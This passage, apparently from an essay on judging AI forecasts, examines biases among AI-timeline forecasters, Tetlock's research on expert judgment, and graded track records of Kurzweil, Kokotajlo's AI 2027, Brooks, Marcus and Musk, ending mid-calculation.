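Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a 50% chance of AI by a certain year, he used that year. For a range he used the midpoint, and for a collection of expert opinions he used the median expert's date. He had to guess when the wording was ambiguous. For example, "within thirty years", written in 2000, could mean a range with its midpoint in 2015 or a deadline of 2030. The database also includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, but he says in *AI timeline prediction data*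 that he no longer stands by it.

Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions that they believed came from experts with 33 from other people. Among the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the others. Predictions often differed by fifty years, even among the experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI showed a similar pattern in how many years away they had put it. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that the experts added anything.

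The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, so the failed group excludes everyone who named a distant year. Armstrong and Sotala also concede that two groups can favour the same waiting time even if one is more accurate.

The comparison between experts and others has a worse problem. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, noticed that the database had no column for whether a person was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the two researchers had apparently misread a column on how each forecaster reached the prediction. One of its eight possible entries, "expert authority", seems to have meant either that an expert gave an opinion without further reasons or that a non-expert relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. The supposed non-experts therefore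 included AI researchers who had given reasons, and five people, including Good and Kurzweil, were in both groups.

Both men agreed that they had made a mistake. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Grace could find it only because they had published their data. However, Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a news story about a much later survey, still repeats the uncorrected finding as a reason not to panic.

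So the database does not rule out that AI researchers know more about AI's arrival than journalists do. The halo effect is still reason enough to read an argument first without its author's name. Forecasters also do disagree widely. If people with similar training give dates fifty years apart, most of them must be far from the truth, whoever counts as an expert.

### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

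In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, proposed that people tend to predict that wonderful technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. If the law held for AI, readers could dismiss many predicted dates as reflecting the forecaster's hope of escaping death.

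Armstrong and Sotala tested whether predicted dates tend to fall near the forecaster's expected death, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen that close.

AI Impacts later cleaned the database by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and made a few additions, which left 65 predictions. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI was −0.017, or practically zero. Under Kelly's law, older forecasters should have predicted much shorter waits than younger ones.

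An individual forecaster may still hope to live to see the Singularity. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for it. But a critic who mentions this needs evidence that his age affected his date, since forecasters in general show no such pattern.

### Differences by field, region and employer

Grace's correction included a new count by Armstrong, who divided the forecasters into four groups. The table below combines his percentages with the median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The percentages and medians may not be based on exactly the same predictions.

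| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are tiny, but the gap of 18 years between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is large. Müller and Bostrom (2016) found a smaller gap when they polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other groups, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI, gave 2048 or 2050.

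Forecasts within a profession can also differ by region, so a summary of what "AI researchers expect" can hide large disagreements. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Those from Asia expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it in about 74. The survey doesn't explain why.

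The same survey asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. Only 29% of those who answered put the chance above 60%, while half put it at 40% or less. Many AI researchers who expected human-level machines therefore did not expect Good's explosion to follow.

AI researchers have also changed their forecasts over time. According to Portfolio, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest round. The median moved 19 years earlier in eight years, a shift about as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, so a quotation from "leading AI researchers" needs a year as well as a profession.

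A forecaster's employer also seems to matter. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that Anthropic ran of its own staff and of American adults. In it, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought that by then AI could do at least 80% of their current work. Some of this difference may come from the work itself. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the adults said it cut the time for a task by at least three-quarters. Comparing Anthropic's researchers with university researchers who do similar work would be a fairer test of the employer's influence.

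The newest AI Impacts survey is poorly suited to that comparison. It went to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. The survey may therefore be missing the people with the best information, who may also predict the earliest dates.

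A forecaster's profession is a poor guide to their opinion, even where professions differ on average. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same three scenarios for 2030. The groups' answers were fairly similar, although AI experts and the public leaned towards faster progress and superforecasters towards slower. Members of every group disagreed widely with one another.

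### Who goes into AI and who speaks up

AGI researchers may predict early dates because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to enter the field. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed students are choosing a career, and 300 expect AGI within twenty years while 700 expect it later. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second go into AGI research, the field gains 30 people who expect AGI soon and 14 who don't. About 68% of these recruits expect AGI soon, compared with 30% of all the students, even though the recruits know no more about AGI than the others.

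A comment on a forum post, *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, compares surveying researchers at AI companies to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but that doesn't show most philosophers are, because believers are more likely to choose the subject.

Public predictions can also skew early because people who expect AI soon are more likely to mention it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may leave it out, so someone collecting predictions will find only the early dates. AI Impacts checked for this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave later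 dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The overall difference was on the order of ten years.

The early years of the field may show the same effect. All six predictions that AI Impacts has from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. But when the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues in the early 1970s, their median estimate was 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The early forecasts that people remember as wildly optimistic came from those who chose to publish a date.

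The other explanation is that AGI researchers expect AGI sooner because they know more. People inside AI companies have used unreleased models and know which experiments have worked. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concedes that such expertise is hard to rule out, so it treats the gaps between groups as roughly the most that selection could explain. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is about two decades. Some of that gap may also come from excessive pessimism among those who stayed out of the field.

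AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* examines whether the spread of predicted dates can show why AGI researchers expect AI sooner than the wider field does. If they underestimate how long their own projects will take, all their dates should be earlier by the same proportion. If the explanation is selection, meaning that people who already expect AI soon are more likely to become AGI researchers, they should look like the most optimistic part of the wider field. Real knowledge might bring their dates closer together. In practice, all of these would produce similar graphs. Surveying the same people before they enter the field and again some years later would help. Their dates should change after they join if knowledge explains the gap, but would already be early when they arrive if selection alone does.

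Until somebody does this, the answer depends partly on how far ahead the forecast looks. Knowledge of unreleased models helps an insider predict next year's models, but it helps much less with 2045, where the optimism that drew the person into the field may influence the forecast more. Adding twenty years to every AGI researcher's date would be a mistake, because it assumes they have learned nothing from their work. But a reader who has already taken the field's early median date into account learns little from one more AGI researcher who agrees with it.

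### One big idea or many

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing whether the way experts think affects their accuracy. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) draws on forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as more of something, less of it, or no change. The experts gave each outcome a probability, for a total of more than 80,000 probabilities by 2003.

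Tetlock scored calibration and also discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen. Someone who gives snow a 10% chance every Christmas Day may be perfectly calibrated, but has no ability to tell a snowy Christmas from a dry one. The two are parts of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b),

where b is how often the events happen overall. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b.

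Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen, and that two forecasters both pick out the same 40 events as likely. Of those 40, 24 happen (60%), and of the other 60, 6 happen (10%). The cautious forecaster says 60% and 10%, and gets a Brier score of 0.15, where lower is better. The confident one says 90% and 0%, and gets 0.192. A forecaster who said 30% every time would get 0.21. Both forecasters know equally well which events are likelier, but the second loses 70% of the benefit over that baseline by being overconfident.

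The average expert in Tetlock's study did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly better at forecasting in their own field than experts from other fields were. Doctorates, years of experience and political views made little difference.

Thinking style mattered more. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between "hedgehogs" and "foxes", terms from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, while foxes combine many ideas, accept exceptions and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, apparently because their knowledge helped them find more reasons to believe what they already thought. When someone who has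 built a career on one theory of progress predicts the singularity, they are making a long-range forecast of this kind.

Two things limit what we can conclude from this about the singularity. First, Tetlock's experts forecast politics and economics, usually no more than ten years ahead. Second, hedgehogs make extreme predictions more often, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one happens. If a singularity comes, some of those who predicted it will have been hedgehogs, who may also have raised many false alarms.

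Tetlock also found that experts whom the media sought out more often tended to be less accurate, mainly because they were overconfident. Journalists may prefer people who tell a simple story with certainty, or attention may make people more certain. Either way, a reader should expect the best-known singularity forecasters to be overconfident. But the finding doesn't show that unknown bloggers are reliable, because Tetlock compared professionals with other professionals.

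### Intelligence, open-mindedness and practice

Later research measured forecasters' traits more directly. For *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied 743 volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. Over two years, the volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. The researchers gave them tests and questionnaires, and recorded how often they revised their forecasts.

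The table gives the rounded correlations with accuracy. A correlation r is hard to picture, so the last column converts it into the chance that, of two random forecasters, the one who scores higher on the trait is also the more accurate. If both traits and accuracy follow bell curves, this chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Trait | Correlation with accuracy | Chance that the higher scorer is more accurate |
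|---|---|---|
| Frequent updating | about 0.5 | 67% |
| Score on an abstract-reasoning test | about 0.2 | 56% |
| Political knowledge | about 0.2 | 56% |
| Open-mindedness on a questionnaire | about 0.1 | 53% |

A reader who always trusted the more open-minded of two forecasters would therefore be right only slightly more often than by tossing a coin. Whether the volunteers described themselves as foxes or hedgehogs also had little to do with their accuracy. These results suggest that asking people how they think is a poor way to find good forecasters. They do not refute Tetlock's earlier result, because the volunteers were an unusually curious group and his questionnaire was longer.

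Frequent updating was the best predictor of accuracy, but it may not cause it. People who return to a question have newer information and probably care more about getting it right. The evidence for training is stronger, because the organisers assigned it at random. Less than an hour of instruction in reasoning about probabilities improved Brier scores by roughly 10%.

The best forecasters also treated forecasting as a skill that takes practice. In the tournament, they could practise on questions whose answers were known within months. A forecaster's willingness to practise helps in predicting the singularity only if the skill carries over from these short-term questions.

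### What poor futurists had in common

The programmer Dan Luu looked at people whose business is the distant future. He took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged those of their predictions that were old enough to check. Every one of them had a poor record. He found several habits that they shared:

- They applied one or two big ideas to everything, such as exponential growth or quantum mechanics.
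- They knew each subject about well enough to talk about it at a party.
- They expected one technology or method to solve almost any problem.
- They rounded facts up in favour of their theory.
- They did not seriously examine their past errors, and used their few successes to sell the next predictions.

Kurzweil's forecast of human lifespans shows how much rounding up can matter. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Anyone still alive at that point could in principle live indefinitely. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, slower than Kurzweil's theory of accelerating progress required. Much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up, which shows little about the maximum human lifespan.

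Luu had to find better forecasters from memory, which he warns could bias the comparison. His examples include the programmer Steve Yegge, who worked at Amazon and Google, and the early leaders of Microsoft. They knew their subject in depth, heard a lot from other people who did, and tended to learn from mistakes. About half of Yegge's predictions came true. Caplan had no failures, but mostly because he bet against other people's rash claims. A perfect record can therefore come from choosing safe predictions.

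Luu's result seems to conflict with Tetlock's finding that specialists had little advantage. The results may differ because a software company soon finds out whether customers want a product, whereas a political commentator can explain away a mistake for years. Luu himself points out that the good forecasters in both studies looked closely at the details of each question. He had written almost all of his essay before he read other people's evaluations of forecasters, so he wasn't just repeating Tetlock. For AI, this favours someone who understands how companies train models over someone who knows only the shape of a trend curve, at least for forecasts of the next few years.

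### What a reader can find in a text

Some of these habits show in what people write. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyse the reasons forecasters gave for their forecasts. The best forecasters compared the event with similar past cases more often and did more to weigh and combine conflicting views. A reader can look for the same habits in a singularity prediction, along with three others.

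An author's reasons against their own view should affect the forecast. An author who lists shortages of chips and electricity, but keeps the same date and the same confidence, may have listed them only to look fair. An author is more convincing when they say how many years a shortage would add or how far it would lower the probability.

A forecaster's admission of error is useful when the forecaster explains what went wrong and what they changed, as in "I underestimated how hard robotics is, so I have moved my dates for physical work ten years later." A remark like "Nobody gets everything right" gives the reader neither. Sotala named the false conclusion and explained how it got into the paper.

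If a forecaster publishes old and new figures, with dates and reasons for the changes, readers can check whether the forecaster responds to evidence in both directions. A forecast unchanged since 2005 may be a sign of stubbornness, but the evidence since then may also have fit it.

A campaigner can imitate all three. Doubts are the easiest to fake because writing them carries no risk. Revising numbers is riskier because opponents can quote the old ones.

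Other traits don't show in a text. Fluent writing doesn't show that an author reasons well, and an author who claims to be open-minded may be mistaken. Measuring an author's calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A reader also can't see how much time an author spent on the question, or what the author left out.

Judging personality from someone's manner is even harder. A newspaper may cut the qualifications from a careful answer, and a nervous speaker can sound less certain than a confident one who holds the same view. Aggressive people can be right too, as Dreyfus was about early AI. When two forecasters have each held the same opinion for thirty years, readers may also be tempted to call the one they disagree with a hedgehog and the one they agree with principled.

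A bad trait doesn't refute an argument either. If a vain forecaster who never admits mistakes argues that an intelligence explosion is near, the way to answer is still to check the evidence for the feedback loop. The forecaster's vanity matters only where the argument relies on a figure that nobody else can check.

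## Scoring a track record

Earlier forecasts are more direct evidence of someone's skill than profession or personality, provided that their dates have passed and somebody has graded them fairly. The score depends heavily on the grading. Kurzweil counted 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct or nearly correct, whereas Luu puts his accuracy at 7%.

### How to grade a record

Scoring a track record starts with collecting every prediction from a defined source, such as one book or one year of posts, before checking how any of them turned out. Someone who already knows the outcomes will remember the hits more easily, and may recognize a vague sentence as a prediction only because something like it happened. A long list can also hide a poor success rate. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to talk about.

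It helps if two readers list the predictions separately. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) used both a human reader and a language model to find the essay's predictions, and the model found two that the human had missed. One was in an aside that included the words "I predict".

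The list should keep each prediction's original wording and date, because forecasters revise both. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When this did not happen, he changed the passage to "1970s and 1980s", according to Luu, and much later he denied ever making predictions. Accounts of a prediction can also differ innocently. Kurzweil says he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, while Luu gives the deadline as 2000. Deep Blue won in 1997, so Kurzweil was right either way, but if it had won in 1999, the grade would have depended on which deadline was correct.

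The next step is to set the grading rule, still without looking at outcomes. It should cover how to split a sentence that makes several claims, whether a near miss gets partial credit, how late an event may come and still count, and how to treat claims that nothing could refute. Luu leaves out statements that something "may well" happen. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's online scoreboard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), counts Altman's remark about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 as a miss, although he said only that they might.

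Several people other than the forecaster should then grade the list independently. Luu describes a futurist who gave himself five out of ten for an old list. Most of the programmers who discussed it online gave him zero, or at most one. Some forecasters are stricter with themselves. Yegge thought that people, including Luu, had scored him too kindly. Graders also make mistakes. When Arb Research graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, it offered a bounty to anyone who found a wrong grade.

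The last step is to count the misses along with the hits and compare the result with a simple baseline. Suppose a list has 40 safe predictions, each of which an informed reader would have given an 80% chance, and 10 bold ones at 10%. That reader would expect 33 of the 50 to come true. A forecaster who gets 33 right has an accuracy of 66% but hasn't beaten the reader. One simple measure of skill is

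skill = (hits − expected hits) / (predictions − expected hits),

which is 0 for 33 hits and about 0.41 for 40. The difficulty is to find out what an informed reader expected at the time, since many things look obvious once they have happened. If the forecasts came with probabilities, the grader can compare the forecaster's Brier score with the baseline's.

### Kurzweil's record

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in an early count he found 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 of them "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct". In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided the same material into 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His well-known 86% success rate counts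 the entirely and essentially correct predictions together.

For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), volunteers graded 172 predictions for 2009 from the same book on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Armstrong recruited nine of the volunteers, and a second group came from Youtopia, a site that awards points for volunteer work. In a later round, 34 assessors graded 105 statements about 2019. Luu graded 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list and found that 4 were right.

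| Who graded | What they graded | Right, or nearly | Wrong, or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early count | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | at most 6% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 assessors | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
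| Luu | 59 predictions for dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The first four rows grade one book's forecasts for 2009, so the gap between 86% and 30% comes from how people divided and graded the text. Luu's list draws on more than one book and mostly concerns 2019, for which the other assessors also found Kurzweil much less accurate. Luu chose the list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86%. But Kurzweil calculated the 86% from the 147 predictions for 2009, so Luu's 7% doesn't directly refute it.

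Luu's grading is also strict. Including three borderline cases that Luu left out would raise the score to 7 out of 62, or 11%. A grade is easiest to interpret next to others from the same grader, and under similar rules Luu gave two other well-known futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, 3% and 10%.

### Compound sentences and partial credit

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Neural networks were, but genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection to find solutions, had not become nearly as important. Luu marks the prediction false because the "and" requires both parts to be true. Someone who scored the parts separately would count one success and one failure, and someone who gave partial credit might call the whole prediction weakly true.

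The choice matters a lot when many sentences make several claims. Imagine twenty sentences with three claims each, and suppose that 60% of the claims come true independently of one another. A grader who scores each claim separately reports 60%. A grader who requires the whole sentence to be true reports about

0.6³ ≈ 22%.

Splitting a prediction into parts can also create easy points. Kurzweil expected intelligent roads to be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, with local roads still mostly conventional. A volunteer for *Assessing Kurzweil* marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half the prediction right, but only for expecting most local roads to stay conventional. The opposite problem arises when three claims depend on a first one. If the first is wrong, the others fail too, and one mistake is counted four times.

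When Kurzweil graded his own predictions, he sometimes counted partial matches as successes. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct, partly on the basis of iPods worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, counting the printer on the desk and noting that each chip would soon contain several computers.

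But he has a fair point about some of the wording. "Commonly" doesn't mean "always", and a smartphone is a personal computer in every way except its name. When he wrote the book, portable computers were heavy machines that people carried under one arm. A grader who looked only at laptops would miss much of what he foresaw.

The score also depends on how the grades are combined. The volunteers' percentages are shares of votes rather than of predictions. If one assessor in eight marked every statement "true" and the rest marked every one "false", about 12% of the votes would be "true", but no statement would have a majority of "true" votes. In the 2019 round, 12% of the votes were "true" and about half were "false". Luu instead averaged the grades for each statement, and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true" and only 32, well below half, rounded to "false". Averages move towards the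 middle whenever graders disagree, so this method produces fewer clear successes and fewer clear failures.

Luu also objects that assessors could skip statements. This is a serious problem for the 2009 study, where Luu counted only 506 grades for 172 predictions, or about three each. It matters less for the 2019 study, because 24 of the 34 assessors graded every statement.

### Late arrivals and Kurzweil's defence

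Kurzweil makes three main arguments against his critics. The first is that they pick out his failures. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. This argument is a good answer to that critic, but not to Armstrong, whose volunteers had the whole set to grade.

He also argues that he made the predictions for decades, not single years, so an event a year or two late should still count. He had expected a supercomputer that could do 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and in 2010 IBM planned to have one running in 2012. Some allowance seems reasonable for a forecast made ten years ahead. But the forecaster should set it in advance, and it should apply equally to events that come too early.

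Kurzweil's third argument, and the most interesting, is that his critics say the things he predicts will take centuries or never happen, not that he is a few years out. He imagines a computer that fails the Turing test in 2029, so that he loses his bet with Kapor, and then passes in 2033. Kapor's charity would get the money, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been right.

Kurzweil would have a better claim than someone who says "never", but a reader deciding what to do before 2029 still needs to know about the four years. Timing matters to that reader as it did to Kurzweil, who began studying trends to time his own projects after noticing that most inventions fail through bad timing, even when the gadget works.

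Whether a forecaster is late by a fixed number of years or by a fixed proportion matters even more for the singularity. Some of Kurzweil's readers have suggested that the predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, he might be ten years early about everything, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Both explanations fit those predictions equally well. For the singularity, which he predicted in 2005 for 2045, the first gives 2055 and the second gives 2085. His 1999 predictions about 2019 can help distinguish them, since most should be true by 2029 on the first explanation and only by 2039 on the second.

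A predicted event can also happen late for reasons that have little to do with the forecast. Kurzweil expected most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, to be remote by 2019. The pandemic arguably made this true for a while in 2020. A grader who awards the point should note that it is little evidence for his theory of accelerating technology.

Armstrong concluded that even a 30% success rate was much better than chance for such specific predictions, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. The criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is well supported, but judging him an acceptable forecaster requires a baseline, and nobody has a good one. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right. Those notes would have been very useful,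 but the reader wasn't sure the book was still at the family home.

Without a baseline, we can still look at what Kurzweil got right. His 2019 statement with the best average grade was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Luu credits him with predicting that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used, which mostly meant that slow trends would continue. The 34 assessors unanimously graded just five statements false, all of them about virtual reality, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images. But another reader pointed out in 2020 that many of Kurzweil's software predictions, such as usable speech recognition and translation apps, had come true in the previous few years, and that the trends of 1999 would not have suggested them. His theory may therefore have worked better for software than for bodies and gadgets,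 which gives his views on AI some support, but much less than the 86% figure suggests.

### Kokotajlo's essay and AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* covers that forecast's claims about 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
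| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

One person produced these grades in about an hour, mostly by intuition. They are not fully independent, because the grader changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. To account for difficulty, the grader rated each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend), then multiplied that rating by a correctness grade of 0 to 2. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. Asimov had averaged 2.50 on the same scale, but his task was much harder because his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

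In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) also interviewed Kokotajlo about his predictions for the later years. Kokotajlo had expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer, in groups he called "bureaucracies", which is close to what people now call agents. He had also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant, and both men counted this as a success. Kokotajlo thought he had been lucky to get the exact years right.

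Collier also raised Kokotajlo's failed predictions. Kokotajlo agreed that he was probably wrong to predict a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political worlds. He added that the effect might be as large as he had feared without anyone noticing, which is hard to test. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He thought developers would train agents on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research. Some of his predictions were too cautious. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions.

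*AI 2027* has a shorter record, and the main grading of it is a self-assessment. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that, overall, events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The AI Futures Project's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. The group expected the best score on a well-known coding test to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. AI's help to researchers grew at 17% of the predicted rate. In a reply to a reader, the group explained that this was largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

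The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, and most of those were close to schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The authors averaged by category instead, so that computing power would not dominate, and put the lower result in their headline even though it was less flattering to them.

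One grade also shows why the original wording matters. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the speed of a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The comparison with the published curve is the right one for grading the forecast that readers saw, though the comparison with the model is more useful for judging the reasoning behind it.

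At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's year between automated coding and superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 the authors revised their figure to about 75%, which would put that period between summer 2027 and the end of 2028. They don't rely on this arithmetic alone, because they expect spending and staff to grow more slowly. Their median dates were already later than the scenario's, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't necessarily mean their medians were wrong.

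Naam, an outsider, judges the scenario less favourably, but he also says that the forecasters he criticises have in many cases been "stunningly accurate". The verdict may change again. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier, and complained that many of the people doing the same should have done so months before.

### Brooks, Marcus and Musk

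Few forecasters on either side of the debate have committed themselves as clearly as Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuums. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of dated predictions. He has graded it himself every January since and plans to continue until 2050. A prediction may have a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date or both, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050.

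The format still favours Brooks in one respect, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early. He predicts that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He will be right if nobody ever builds one, and so far anyone who expected no change would have done just as well.

His entries with both dates are more informative. He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to appear between 2023 and 2027, and he later counted large language models as that event. The timing was good, but language models are a product of deep learning, so another grader might have marked the prediction wrong. He also said that no driverless taxi service would open in a major American city before 2022. Waymo opened one to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so the grade depends on what counts as a major city. Outside graders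 should decide such cases.

Marcus also publishes predictions for the year ahead and grades them himself. For 2024 he expected seven to ten models as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, price wars, modest profits and no reliable cure for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. He also predicted no massive advance, meaning either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Most of these predictions held up well, but several were that a hard problem would remain unsolved for another year, which is usually a safe bet. The prediction about a massive advance needed a rule for what counts as one, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model that year under the name o1, and people who think it was a breakthrough will grade Marcus differently from people who don't.

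Musk's dates have repeatedly been too early. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. He later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger marks that guess as missed. That verdict seems right if the claim covers everything people do with their minds, though Musk never specified a test.

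The same scoreboard counts only one hit among five settled forecasts, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest forecasts, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all AI forecasts fail. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is kinder to the heads of AI companies. He thinks a reader who took their six-month forecasts to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Todd would call a forecast that came true a year late reasonable, even though the scoreboard counts it as a miss. A reader needs to know both that the forecast missed its date and that it later came true, because someone who is regularly late by a similar factor can still be useful once the reader corrects for the delay.

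The scores of habitual optimists and habitual sceptics also need care. Suppose one person says every year for ten years that there is a 90% chance of a breakthrough in the next twelve months, another says 10% each time, and the breakthrough comes in the tenth year. The optimist's Brier score is

(9 × 0.81 + 0.01) / 10 = 0.73,

and the sceptic's is

(9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09.

The sceptic deserves the better score. But neither forecaster anticipated that the tenth year would be different, since both gave the same forecast every time. Someone who had raised the probability from 10% to 60% for the tenth year would have scored 0.025 and given useful warning.

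### Luck and selection

If 1,000 people each make five calls that are no better than coin flips, about

1,000 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 31

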